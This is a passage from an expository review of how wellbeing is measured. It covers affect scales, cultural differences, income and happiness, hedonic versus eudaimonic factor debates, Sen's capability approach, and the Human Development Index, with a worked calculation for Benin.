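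Defenders of separate dimensions point out that positive and negative affect have different correlates. In the studies that Watson and colleagues review, negative affect was related to stress and health complaints, and positive affect to social activity. This would make sense if the brain had one system for responding to threats and another for responding to rewards. But the pattern could also fit the map, if company makes people both happier and more energetic. It is therefore a better reason to report pleasant and unpleasant feeling separately than to accept any particular theory of why they differ.

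The correlation between positive and negative feelings depends partly on the time frame, because it is hard to be delighted and miserable in the same minute but easy to be both in the same month. The psychologists Ed Diener and Robert Emmons found in 1984 that the inverse correlation between their scales weakened as the period lengthened. Watson and colleagues did not find this with the PANAS, where the correlation was −0.15 for the present moment and −0.23 for the past year. Perhaps its positive and negative words were not opposite enough for a longer period to weaken the correlation. Questions about how often people have each feeling should also produce a stronger inverse correlation than questions about how intensely they have it. Time spent feeling good leaves less time for feeling bad, but someone who feels everything intensely may score high on both.

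Subtracting negative from positive scores also discards information. On the SPANE, someone who rates every item 1 and someone who rates every item 5 both have a balance of zero, although the first has rarely or never had any of the listed feelings in the past four weeks and the second has had all of them, pleasant and unpleasant, very often or always. Readers of a survey that reported only the balance could not tell these two people apart, though a hedonist might accept that their lives are going equally well.

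### Feeling good and bad across cultures

Most of these correlations come from American samples, and East Asian samples show a different pattern. In *Culture, Emotion, and Well-being*, Kitayama, Markus and Kurokawa (2000) asked 913 American and Japanese students how often they had various emotions. Americans who often felt good tended to feel bad less often, whereas Japanese students who often felt good tended to feel bad more often. In *Cultural influences on the relation between pleasant emotions and unpleasant emotions*, Schimmack, Oishi and Diener (2002) compared student samples from 38 nations and found that the inverse correlation was weaker in Asian nations. They linked this to East Asian traditions of thought in which opposites can coexist.

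A more mundane explanation is that people differ in how readily they give high ratings. If some respondents tick "often" for nearly everything and others tick "rarely", pleasant and unpleasant scores will rise together regardless of what people feel. If this habit varies more in one country than in another, the correlations between the two scores will differ too.

Experience sampling lets researchers compare the same person's feelings at different moments. Scollon, Diener and colleagues (2005) did this with students from five cultural groups, including European Americans, Japanese and Indians, in *An experience sampling and cross-cultural investigation of the relation between pleasant and unpleasant affect*. In every group, people felt less bad at moments when they felt better. The cultural difference appeared when the researchers compared different people's averages, so it seems to lie in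 how much pleasant and unpleasant feeling each person reports overall.

People also differ in how they would like to feel. In *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (2006), Jeanne Tsai, Brian Knutson and Helene Fung asked European Americans, Asian Americans and Hong Kong Chinese about their actual and ideal feelings. With actual feelings held constant, both American groups valued excitement and similar states more than the Hong Kong Chinese did. The Hong Kong Chinese and the Asian Americans valued calm more than the European Americans did. Culture made more difference to ideal feelings than to actual ones. In all three groups, a larger gap between actual and ideal feelings was associated with more depression.

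The choice of words is therefore more than a technical problem, because the PANAS counts excitement and leaves out calm, which happens to suit the European American ideal. To find out whether people's emotional lives are going well by their own standards, a researcher would need to ask what they want to feel. A strict hedonist could reply that only the pleasantness of a feeling matters, not whether anyone wanted it.

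The largest study of whether people everywhere divide up feelings the same way used dictionaries and word lists instead of questionnaires. Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, examined 24 emotion concepts across 2,474 languages. They looked for words that cover two concepts, such as a Persian word for both grief and regret, assuming that speakers see such concepts as similar. They then built a network of these links for each of 20 language families and compared the networks.

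The networks differed considerably. Anger was close to envy in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus, but closer to hate and pride in the Austronesian languages. Language families located near one another had more similar networks, which suggests that some of the similarity comes from contact. But valence (whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant) and physiological activation (close to what psychologists call arousal) helped to organise the networks in every family. These are the two axes of the map, and finding them did not require rating scales.

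This is good evidence that people nearly everywhere distinguish pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones. It is weaker evidence about particular emotions, because linguists had to match local words to a common list of concepts and probably lost some of the meaning. We also can't infer from shared words for a feeling how much that feeling matters to a good life.

### How much feelings count towards satisfaction

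One way to approach that last question is to see how closely people's life satisfaction follows their feelings. Suh, Diener and colleagues (1998) did so in *The Shifting Basis of Life Satisfaction Judgments Across Cultures*, using two data sets that together covered 61 nations and 62,446 people. They found that emotions and life satisfaction were more strongly correlated in more individualist nations. The strength of that link correlated with individualism at 0.52 in one data set and 0.48 in the other. In individualist nations, people's emotions predicted their satisfaction far better than their beliefs about how satisfied one ought to be, while in collectivist nations the two predicted it about equally well.

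Suh and colleagues concluded that people in individualist cultures consult their feelings when they judge their lives, while people in collectivist cultures also consult social norms. This is plausible, but unreliable scales would also weaken the correlation between feelings and life satisfaction. Part of the data came from the World Values Survey, which used Bradburn's questions. If these questions were less reliable in translation, random error would make feelings look less important in the countries that used translated versions.

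*The Role of Positive and Negative Emotions in Life Satisfaction Judgment Across Nations* (Kuppens, Realo and Diener, 2008) analyzed positive and negative emotions separately, using answers from 8,557 people in 46 countries. Overall, frequent positive emotions were more strongly related to life satisfaction than infrequent negative ones. The relationship with negative emotions was stronger in individualist nations, while the relationship with positive emotions was stronger in nations where people put self-expression above economic and physical security.

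National averages give a similar result for positive emotions. Helliwell and colleagues analysed Gallup data from 155 countries, holding constant income, health, social support and three other factors. Countries where positive emotions were 10 percentage points more common scored about 0.2 points higher on the ladder, while negative emotions made no detectable difference. If satisfaction were simply a summary of affect balance, negative emotions should lower it about as much as positive emotions raise it.

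### Income, feelings and life evaluation

Affect and life evaluation also relate differently to income, the most heavily studied of people's circumstances. Kahneman and Deaton found that Americans' average position on the ladder rose steadily with the logarithm of household income, so each doubling of income went with a similar gain. Emotional wellbeing rose too, but only up to about $75,000 a year. People with household incomes above $120,000 were 0.23 points higher on the ladder than those with incomes of $90,000 to $120,000, but they reported hardly any more positive feeling.

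Other circumstances were also related differently to emotion and to the ladder. Spending the previous day alone was about seven times as strongly associated with positive feeling as a roughly fourfold difference in income was, but it was less strongly associated with the ladder than income was. This is partly because the emotion questions were about that same day. Across individuals, none of the emotion measures correlated with the ladder at more than 0.31, though yes-or-no answers about a single day are a noisy measure of how someone usually feels.

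Killingsworth then found no plateau in his smartphone data. Average feeling rose with the logarithm of income at the same rate above $80,000 as below it. He and Kahneman had reached opposite conclusions, so they reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found a plateau at about $100,000, but only among the least happy 15% to 20% of people. For most of the others, happiness kept rising with income, and among the happiest it rose faster above $100,000.

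"Income and Emotional Well-Being: A Conflict Resolved" traces much of the disagreement over whether happiness plateaus as income rises to the Gallup survey's yes-or-no questions. High earners in that survey already had 89% of the maximum score for positive feeling, so researchers could use the answers to identify unhappy people but not to separate the happy from the very happy. The plateau in the Gallup data therefore described how unhappiness changes with income.

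In *Income and emotional well-being*, Bennedsen (2024) reanalysed the same data, but used a statistical procedure to estimate the income at which the trend changes instead of fixing it at $100,000. The best-fitting point was around $200,000, and above it the relationship was flat for happy and unhappy people alike. But only three income brackets, containing slightly more than 9% of the sample, lie above that point, and Bennedsen says firm conclusions need more research. CBS News reports that Killingsworth has since found even higher life satisfaction among very wealthy people, but that result doesn't show whether their daily feelings are also better.

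The dispute is about the shape of a small effect. In the smartphone data, income correlated at 0.09 with momentary feeling and 0.17 with life satisfaction. On a 100-point scale, the typical person in a household earning $250,000 felt about five points better than the typical person in one earning $15,000.

Differences between countries are larger, and here too the result may depend on the questions. An earlier analysis of Gallup data found that national income correlated at 0.78 with life satisfaction, 0.29 with positive affect and −0.04 with negative affect. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling (2026), in *Economic development and emotional well-being*, suspected that Gallup's yes-or-no questions were too crude, so they used the European Social Survey, in which 177,948 people in 33 countries said how much of the past week they had felt happy, enjoyed life, felt sad or felt depressed. Each question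 had four possible answers. National income correlated at 0.85 with this measure of affect and at 0.75 with life satisfaction. Affect and life satisfaction correlated at 0.81. When a country's income rose above its own average, both tended to rise too.

These results are evidence against the idea that national wealth improves only people's opinions of their lives. They don't show that the response scale caused the earlier result, because the set of countries changed along with the questions. European countries are more alike than the countries in Gallup's poll, which include some, especially in Latin America, where people report far more positive emotion than national income would suggest. People may also respond to "Enjoyed life" by evaluating their week as well as reporting their feelings, which would make the two measures agree more closely.

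### The experience machine

Suppose researchers ran experience sampling inside Nozick's experience machine. A person who had chosen nothing but pleasure would answer "Very good" at every signal, and she would be right. The woman with the unfaithful husband was wrong about having got what she wanted because her beliefs were false, but false beliefs do not make a report of pleasure false. Affect balance would measure what it is supposed to measure in the machine, and everyone there would have an excellent score.

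Anyone who still thinks that life in the experience machine would go badly is objecting to hedonism, not to the scale. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued against plugging in because we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them, we want to be a certain sort of person, and we want contact with a reality that people did not make.

Agreement about what feels good is separate from agreement that feeling good is what makes a life go well. There is strong evidence for the first kind of agreement. Languages across the world distinguish pleasant from unpleasant feelings, and people in very different cultures feel less bad at the moments when they feel better. This evidence doesn't show whether they would accept a pleasant illusion as a good life. Studies of life satisfaction come closer to testing the second kind of agreement, but they measure what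 people's judgements of their lives correlate with, and a hedonist can say that people who give weight to social norms are judging by the wrong standard.

People's answers about the machine also vary with what they are told about life outside it. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and then to say whether they would leave. 46% chose to stay when told nothing about their life outside, compared with 87% when told that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison. Some of the reluctance to plug in may therefore be attachment to the life one already has. But if the students cared only about pleasure, it is hard to see why about half of them would have left a pleasant life for an unknown one.

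## Eudaimonic measures and whether all wellbeing scales share one factor

The students who would have left De Brigard's machine presumably wanted more from life than pleasant feelings. Psychologists use eudaimonic scales to try to measure what else might matter. These scales are useful only if they detect differences between people that questions about satisfaction and feelings miss. Psychologists disagree about whether they do, and the correlations they cite between the two kinds of measure range from about 0.60 to 0.98.

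### Ryff's dimensions, basic needs and PERMA

In 1989 the American psychologist Carol Ryff argued that research on satisfaction and mood had neglected much of what it is to function well. She drew on Aristotle and on twentieth-century psychologists such as Abraham Maslow, who wrote about self-actualisation, and Viktor Frankl, who wrote about finding meaning in hardship. She looked for points on which they converged and arrived at six dimensions. Ryff, Boylan and Kirsch (2021), in *Eudaimonic and Hedonic Well-Being*, define them roughly as follows:

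- Self-acceptance: a positive attitude to oneself, faults included, and to one's past.
- Positive relations with others: warm, trusting relationships and concern for other people's welfare.
- Autonomy: judging oneself by one's own standards and resisting social pressure.
- Environmental mastery: managing daily life and shaping one's surroundings to suit one's needs.
- Purpose in life: having aims and a sense that life has meaning.
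- Personal growth: continuing to develop and to realise one's potential.

On this view, a hard life can still go well in some ways. Someone who has fled a war and is learning a new language and trade may feel bad most days and be far from satisfied, yet score high on growth and purpose. The sitcom enthusiast would probably feel good and be satisfied, but score low on growth and purpose.

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, has a shorter list. Martela and Sheldon (2019), in *Clarifying the Concept of Well-Being*, describe its three basic needs as the sense of acting willingly (autonomy), of being effective at what one does (competence), and of being in mutually caring relationships (relatedness). The theory also claims that all human beings share these needs because of how they evolved, and that meeting them makes people more satisfied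 and happier. If volunteering makes someone happier, for instance, it may be because it brings her closer to other people.

Autonomy means something different in self-determination theory than in Ryff's scale. A woman who gladly takes her parents' advice about whom to marry acts willingly, so self-determination theorists would count her as autonomous. She might still score low on Ryff's scale, where agreeing that one tends to be influenced by people with strong opinions lowers the score. Disabato, Goodman and Kashdan (2025), in *The hierarchical framework of wellbeing (HiFWB)*, leave Ryff's version out of their list of examples because they doubt that non-conformity is good in every culture. Ryff herself has described autonomy as the most Western of her dimensions.

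Martin Seligman, one of the founders of positive psychology, proposed PERMA in 2011. The letters stand for positive emotions, engagement (being absorbed in what one is doing), relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Most of these overlap with Ryff's list, but engagement is new, and including positive emotions means the model covers feeling as well as functioning. Seligman holds that people pursue each element for its own sake. He and his colleagues compare the five elements to the dials in a car, since drivers want separate dials for speed, distance and fuel. The comparison holds only if people sometimes score high on one element and low on another.

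Martela and Sheldon found at least 45 ways of measuring eudaimonic wellbeing, which together covered 63 constructs, from serenity to volunteering. They cite a review of five common questionnaires that found no element common to all five. They also cite correlations between hedonic and eudaimonic states that ranged from −0.3 to 0.8 depending on the measures, so there is no general answer to how closely eudaimonia and happiness are related.

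### The case for one factor

Most of the evidence for a single kind of wellbeing comes from comparisons with "subjective wellbeing", Diener's term for the combination of life satisfaction, frequent positive affect and infrequent negative affect. Disabato, Goodman and colleagues (2016), in *Different types of well-being?*, compared subjective wellbeing with Ryff's dimensions, which psychologists often call "psychological wellbeing". They estimated a latent correlation of 0.96 between the factors underlying the two sets of scores.

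According to The Creativity Post's *How Many Ways Can We Measure Well-Being?*, the sample was 7,617 adults from 109 countries. The latent correlation between the two factors was above 0.90 in each of seven world regions, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one country. The two factors also had similar correlations with other characteristics, differing by 0.07 on average. But only 18% to 44% of the participants came from outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, depending on how these are defined. The results for other regions therefore rest on far fewer people than the total suggests.

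Goodman, Disabato and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring well-being*, ran a similar test of PERMA with 517 American adults recruited online. They measured subjective wellbeing with the SWLS, one question about happiness and three about negative emotions. Its latent correlation with PERMA was 0.98. The correlation was still 0.95 when they removed happiness and positive emotions, so it doesn't seem to be high mainly because both models include positive emotions.

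They also compared how the two factors correlated with 24 strengths of character, such as curiosity, kindness and bravery. The correlations differed by 0.02 on average and by at most 0.07, for self-regulation. Finally, they looked for types of people, such as a group with plenty of meaning but little satisfaction. They found only low, medium and high groups, with average scores on every element rising from each group to the next.

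The 0.98 correlation between the factors reflects only what the five PERMA elements have in common, because in this kind of model anything peculiar to engagement or relationships goes into the error term. The elements themselves correlate less strongly. Engagement correlated with life satisfaction at only 0.38, or about 0.52 after correcting for reliabilities of 0.58 and 0.92. Goodman and colleagues accept that the elements differ, and argue only that combining them into PERMA does not produce a second kind of wellbeing. Some of the agreement may also come from shared method variance, since participants answered every question on the same five-point scale, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".

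Disabato and colleagues (2025) put a general factor they call "h" at the top of a hierarchy, much as intelligence researchers put general intelligence, or "g", above verbal and spatial ability. Broad perspectives such as subjective and psychological wellbeing sit below "h", followed by groups of related contents and then specific characteristics such as purpose. They acknowledge that models with several factors fitted significantly better than one-factor models in every sample they review, but doubt that the extra complexity is always worth it. They define general wellbeing as "the experience of personally valued fulfillment within one's life". An objective list theorist would reject this definition because it makes wellbeing depend on what a person values and experiences.

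### Five measures in the same people

Margolis and colleagues chose measures to match philosophers' theories instead of psychologists' models. Their three online samples, of 504, 303 and 406 people, were mainly British and American. They measured hedonic wellbeing with 12 emotion words, including calm ones such as "peaceful/serene". They measured life satisfaction with their own six-statement Riverside scale and desire fulfilment with ratings of six personal desires. The Riverside Eudaimonia Scale has five statements about attainments, such as having realised one's creative, intellectual or athletic potential. The last measure, the "Rich and Sexy Well-Being Scale", has 16 statements about wealth, beauty, sex and social status, which many people want but philosophers seldom list as components of wellbeing.

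The table gives the correlations after correction for unreliability, pooled across the samples that took each pair of measures.

| | Hedonic | Life satisfaction | Desire fulfilment | Eudaimonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0.79 | | | |
| Desire fulfilment | 0.71 | 0.77 | | |
| Eudaimonia | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 | |
| Rich and Sexy | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Random error can't explain why these figures fall short of 1, because they are already corrected for it. For comparison, a single question in the same study about how satisfied people were with the fulfilment of their desires correlated almost perfectly with life satisfaction (0.93) and desire fulfilment (0.98), although participants answered it just after looking over their fulfilment ratings.

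Even so, the table is consistent with one dominant factor. To see how many factors a set of correlations suggests, researchers calculate its eigenvalues. If each of the five scores has a variance of 1, the total variance is 5. The first eigenvalue is the most variance that any single weighted combination of the scores can capture, the second is the most that another combination, uncorrelated with the first, can add, and so on. Here the eigenvalues were 3.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The first combination captures 3.6 ÷ 5, or about 72% of the variance, and each of the others captures less variance than a single original score.

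Moderate correlations are enough to produce a first eigenvalue this large, so it is weaker evidence for a single kind of wellbeing than it may seem. If every pair of five measures correlates at r, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 4r, which is 3.6 at the table's average correlation of about 0.65. Two measures that correlate at 0.65 share only about 42% of their variance, so the first eigenvalue can be large even if each measure has plenty of content of its own. When Margolis and colleagues analysed the individual questions instead of the scale totals, they could sort the questions into eight sensible groups, including wealth, beauty, sex, life satisfaction, and positive and negative affect. Questions about eudaimonia and social status fell into the same group.

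Correlations are also a poor guide to how often people's lives go well by one standard and badly by another. If two sets of scores have a bivariate normal distribution and correlate at 0.96, about 9% of people will be above average on one and below average on the other. At 0.62, the correlation between hedonic wellbeing and eudaimonia, the figure is about 29%. Many of these people will be close to average on both, but some will have high hedonic wellbeing and low eudaimonia, or the reverse.

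Ryff and colleagues report that in an earlier national survey of American adults, some participants had much higher hedonic than eudaimonic wellbeing, and others had the reverse. Goodman and colleagues' three groups could still include such people, because their method sorts people by their most typical patterns of scores. A group with medium average scores on every element can include individuals who are high on one element and low on another.

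### Why the correlations differ so much

One reason is that the questions overlap. Ryff's questionnaire asks people how pleased they are with how their life story has turned out, which could easily be an SWLS item. It also asks how often the demands of everyday life get them down, which is close to a question about negative affect. Correlations between this questionnaire and measures of satisfaction and mood therefore partly reflect shared content.

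Margolis and colleagues gave two of their samples an 18-statement version of Ryff's questionnaire. It correlated at 0.85 with life satisfaction and 0.76 with hedonic wellbeing, compared with 0.72 and 0.62 for the Riverside Eudaimonia Scale. Replacing statements that overlap with satisfaction and mood with statements about attainments therefore lowers the correlations noticeably. Ryff might reply that a positive attitude to oneself is part of functioning well, and that a scale without it measures something narrower. The Riverside scale also does not measure attainments directly, since people judge for themselves whether they have realised their potential.

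Question content can't fully explain the difference, because even with Ryff's questionnaire these correlations are well below 0.96. Margolis and colleagues correlated whole scores, which include whatever is specific to growth or purpose, whereas the 0.96 is a correlation between factors that exclude it.

The correlation between factors also depends on the choice of factor model. Most of the very high figures come from confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher decides in advance which factor each score belongs to and sets its loadings on all the others to zero. Joshanloo (2015), in *Revisiting the Empirical Distinction Between Hedonic and Eudaimonic Aspects of Well-Being*, argued that this inflates the correlation. In his data from 3,986 American adults, a confirmatory model gave a correlation of 0.82 between the hedonic and psychological factors. An exploratory model, in which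 every score could load on every factor, gave 0.60.

The inflation is easiest to see with two of Ryff's dimensions. Environmental mastery correlated with positive affect at 0.58, and personal growth did so at only 0.41. In the confirmatory model, the only connection between positive affect and either dimension runs through the two factors:

predicted correlation = loading of positive affect × correlation between factors × loading of the dimension

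The loadings were 0.80 for positive affect, 0.84 for mastery and 0.75 for growth. The factors would have to correlate at about 0.86 to reproduce positive affect's correlation with mastery exactly, but at about 0.69 to reproduce its correlation with growth. The model allows only one value, so the estimate of 0.82 is a compromise across all the dimensions. Mastery and self-acceptance raise it because they correlate strongly with mood.

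In the exploratory model, mastery loads at 0.56 on the hedonic factor and 0.39 on the psychological one. The hedonic factor now directly accounts for most of mastery's correlation with positive affect, so the estimated correlation between the two factors is lower. Self-acceptance also loads on both, at 0.48 and 0.51. The exploratory model fitted better too, scoring 0.941 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit, against 0.896 for the confirmatory model and 0.822 for a single factor. In later studies by Joshanloo and his colleagues, with Dutch, New Zealand and Iranian samples, no two factors correlated above 0.71.

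| Study | What it compared | Method | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman and colleagues | Subjective wellbeing and PERMA | Confirmatory | 0.98 |
| Disabato, Goodman and colleagues (2016) | Subjective and psychological wellbeing | Confirmatory | 0.96 |
| Goodman and colleagues | Two factors in the same answers | Exploratory | 0.85 |
| Joshanloo | Hedonic and psychological factors | Confirmatory | 0.82 |
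| Margolis and colleagues | Hedonic scale and Ryff's questionnaire | Corrected scores | 0.76 |
| Margolis and colleagues | Hedonic and Riverside eudaimonia scales | Corrected scores | 0.62 |
| Joshanloo | Hedonic and psychological factors | Exploratory | 0.60 |

The true figure may not be 0.60, because an exploratory model can fit the data equally well with its factors rotated to many different angles, and the correlation between them depends on the rule the analyst uses to pick one. The factors also change meaning. Joshanloo's hedonic factor includes a good deal of mastery and self-acceptance, so it doesn't quite match what Diener meant by subjective wellbeing. When Goodman and colleagues ran an exploratory model, relationships joined satisfaction and emotion in one factor, while engagement, meaning and accomplishment formed the other. These factors may represent two kinds of wellbeing,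 but neither theory predicts this division.

Results in other languages are mixed too. Giuntoli et al. (2017) gave Diener's scales of flourishing and of pleasant and unpleasant feeling to Italian students, unemployed people and a comparison group. Separate factors for flourishing and feeling fitted the data better than a single factor, and flourishing was more closely related to life satisfaction than feeling was.

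Some researchers avoid choosing between one factor and several by using a bifactor model, in which each score depends on a general wellbeing factor, a specific factor such as eudaimonia, and error. The largest such study that Disabato and colleagues review measured 14 characteristics of wellbeing in 7,521 people. Almost all the characteristics loaded above 0.40 on the general factor, and the remaining correlations between them averaged less than 0.10. Margolis and colleagues think a model of this kind explains their data, with the general factor producing the one large eigenvalue and the specific factors allowing different kinds of wellbeing to correlate with different traits.

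### Whether highly correlated measures measure the same thing

Among children aged five to twelve, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. They are still separate traits, since reading to children improves their vocabulary without making them taller. Researchers can tell two correlated traits apart by finding something that affects, or at least correlates with, one and not the other.

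In Margolis and colleagues' data, open-mindedness, one of the "Big Five" personality traits, correlated at 0.45 with eudaimonia but at only 0.07 with life satisfaction. A psychologist who measured only life satisfaction might conclude that a programme to make people more curious and imaginative had done nothing for their wellbeing.

There is a mathematical limit to how different such correlations can be. If two measures correlate at r, and a trait correlates at a with one of them, its correlation with the other must lie within this range:

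a × r ± √((1 − a²) × (1 − r²))

Assuming a correlation of 0.07 between open-mindedness and life satisfaction, the correlation between open-mindedness and eudaimonia could be at most about 0.35 if life satisfaction and eudaimonia correlated at 0.96. If they correlated at 0.72, as Margolis and colleagues found, it could be as high as 0.74. The observed 0.45 is therefore consistent with their estimate, but would be impossible if the two measures were as closely related as the factors in the 2016 study. In Goodman and colleagues' study, the character strengths most similar to open-mindedness correlated about equally with both factors, as expected from a latent correlation of 0.98. Curiosity, for instance, correlated at 0.22 with subjective wellbeing and 0.26 with PERMA.

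Part of the 0.45 correlation may come from overlapping questions. Creative imagination was the aspect of open-mindedness most closely related to eudaimonia, at 0.57, and one of the five eudaimonia statements is partly about having realised one's creative potential. But intellectual curiosity also correlated with eudaimonia, at 0.38, and hardly at all with life satisfaction, at 0.05.

Some traits correlate positively with one measure of wellbeing and negatively with another. Narcissism correlated at −0.17 with hedonic wellbeing and 0.23 with the Rich and Sexy scale. Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people, correlated with the same two measures at −0.13 and 0.20. People with these traits may be better at acquiring wealth and status, or they may rate themselves more highly. Either way, treating the scales as interchangeable would be a mistake.

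Different correlates are good evidence only when the measures are clearly distinct to begin with. Barbara Fredrickson and her colleagues reported that hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing are associated with different patterns of gene activity. A critique, *More Questions than Answers*, reanalysed a sample of 122 people, found little support for two separate factors in the questionnaire the team had used, and concluded that the data could not justify a claim about separate effects. When two scores are nearly the same, a small chance difference between them can be mistaken for a real effect, especially in a small sample. The finding on open-mindedness is better supported because it comes from more than 1,200 people and from scales that share much less of their variance.

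Self-determination theory suggests another reason for caution. If good relationships and a sense of competence make people happy, measures of needs and of happiness will correlate strongly, as exercise and fitness do, even though one causes the other. The correlation would then depend on people getting their happiness in the usual ways. People in the experience machine would be happy without real friends or accomplishments, although they would believe they had them and might say so on Ryff's questionnaire.

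## Capabilities and objective indices

The capability approach judges how well people live by what they are really able to do and be, rather than by what they believe or feel about their lives. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in a 1979 lecture, and it underlies the best-known objective index of how people live, the United Nations' Human Development Index.

### Resources, functionings and capabilities

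Sen distinguishes resources, functionings and capabilities, which discussions of living standards tend to confuse. A resource is a means, such as income or a bicycle. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as cycling to work or being well nourished. A capability is a functioning the person could achieve, whether or not she chooses to. A bicycle gives most people the capability to get about, but it does nothing for someone without legs, and little for someone who lives where the roads are bad.

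Resources are an unreliable guide to functionings. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, imagines two poor people. One has a higher income and eats more, but is more undernourished because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Sen also notes that the British working class grew hardly any richer between 1780 and 1820, yet the death rate fell steadily. Between 1820 and 1840 their wealth rose a little, but the death rate stopped falling and began to climb.

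The same capability can also cost more in one place than in another. Adam Smith wrote about being able to appear in public without shame, which takes better clothes and shoes in a rich society than in a poor one. Sen uses this example to explain why poverty lines rise as countries grow richer.

Functionings, the things a person actually does or is, also leave out the options that person had. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* describes two equally undernourished people, one fasting and the other starving. The person who fasts could eat and the person who starves could not, and Sen thinks this matters to how well off each of them is. Fasting could itself be counted as an achievement, perhaps a religious one, but that would still take the option of eating into account, because going hungry is fasting only if the person could eat.

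Options that people do not take are hard to observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) discusses people who have a legal right to vote but live 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station with no transport, and others who live near one but risk violence if they use it. Turnout figures would not distinguish either group from people who could easily have voted but stayed at home. Counting options does not help much, since a tenth brand of washing powder adds an option without improving anyone's life. Eradicating malaria does improve people's lives, even though, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it removes the "option" of living with malaria.

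### Contentment under deprivation

Sen objects to measuring wellbeing by happiness or satisfaction because people adjust to what they can expect. In Sen's example, a man is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made him satisfied with his lot. Desires adjust too. People who have been repeatedly defeated "lack the courage to desire things" that luckier people take for granted, so their few desires may all be fulfilled even though their lives are wretched. Philosophers call these adjusted desires adaptive preferences.

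Sen accepts that happiness is good for people but denies that it is the only thing that counts. He objects that comparisons of people's satisfaction are biased, not that they are impossible. In his view, the worse people's circumstances are, the more their answers overstate how good those circumstances are. Spearman's correction for random error does not remove this bias.

Some adaptation seems healthy, however. Few people would say that a pianist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching has a false sense of satisfaction. Sen remarks that someone can learn to be happy without a thing and still value it, which suggests one way to tell healthy adaptation from harmful adaptation. If a contented labourer would still, on reflection, value good health and schooling for himself, his contentment conceals a loss. If he would not, the critic has to say that he is wrong about his own life. Hedonists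 will not say this if he really feels good. Defenders of the life satisfaction theory can add that a judgement must be free as well as informed to count.

### Lists of what matters

Sen has declined to draw up a fixed list of the functionings that matter, because he thinks the people concerned should decide by public discussion and democratic procedures. They need not agree completely. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, four people give literacy one half, one third, one quarter and one fifth of the weight they give health, yet all four prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health.

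The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities that she thinks every constitution should guarantee up to some threshold: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment.

Other people reached their lists differently. Len Doyal and Ian Gough asked what anyone needs in order to avoid serious harm and take part in society, whatever their goals. They answered physical health and autonomy, and listed 11 "intermediate" needs that serve these two. The legal philosopher John Finnis asked which goods make an action intelligible without further explanation, and named seven. For the World Bank's *Voices of the Poor* project, published around 2000, researchers discussed with poor people in dozens of countries what makes a life good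 or bad.

| | Nussbaum | Doyal and Gough | Finnis | *Voices of the Poor* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Life, bodily health | Physical health | Life | Bodily wellbeing |
| Relationships | Affiliation, emotions | Primary relationships | Friendship | Social wellbeing |
| Choice | Practical reason, political control | Autonomy | Practical reasonableness | Freedom of choice and action |
| Safety | Bodily integrity | Physical and economic security | – | Security |
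| Material things | Property, work | Food, water, housing | – | Having enough |
| Knowledge | Senses, imagination and thought | Education | Knowledge | – |
| Religion | Within thought | – | Religion | Within peace of mind |
| Play | Play | – | Play | – |
| Other species | Other species | – | – | – |

Health, relationships and some form of choice appear on all four lists. Safety and material things are missing only from Finnis's, probably because he was listing things good in themselves, and money and shelter are mostly means. Play appears on two lists, and other species appear only on Nussbaum's. The matches are also looser than they appear in the table. For choice, Finnis lists practical reasonableness, which is ordering one's life intelligently, while many of the poor people in the World Bank's interviews wanted freedom from the demands of landlords, employers and officials.

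The philosophers did not work independently. Nussbaum began from Aristotle, and Finnis from Thomas Aquinas, who took much of his ethics from Aristotle. Sen thanks Nussbaum for pointing out the link between his idea of functionings and Aristotle's *Politics*. Doyal and Gough had read Sen, and Gough later compared their list of needs with Nussbaum's capabilities in *Lists and thresholds* (2003). In 2002 the economist Sabina Alkire brought together many such lists from philosophy, psychology and poverty research, but she compared them with an account based on Finnis's.

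The interviews in *Voices of the Poor* are the best evidence that the overlap does not come entirely from Aristotle, because few participants can have read this literature. But researchers chose the headings, and "freedom of choice and action" sounds much like Sen. The interviews are therefore better evidence that health, family, safety and having enough recur than they are for any particular way of dividing up the rest.

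### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index since 1990. It combines health, education and income, and scores each of them by where a country falls between a fixed minimum and maximum, which UNDP calls goalposts:

dimension index = (actual value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

The goalposts in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) appear below, with the figures for Benin in 2023. Income is in dollars adjusted for price differences between countries.

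| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum | Benin | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 20 | 85 | 60.8 | 0.628 |
| Schooling a child can expect (years) | 0 | 18 | 10.4 | 0.578 |
| Average schooling of adults (years) | 0 | 15 | 3.2 | 0.213 |
| National income per person | $100 | $75,000 | $3,806 | 0.550 |

The education index is the average of the two schooling figures, or 0.396. The overall index is the geometric mean of the three dimensions:

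HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3) = (0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515

This puts Benin in the lowest of UNDP's four categories, which covers every country below 0.550. An ordinary average of the three would be 0.525. The geometric mean is lower because it penalises countries that do much worse in one dimension than in the others.

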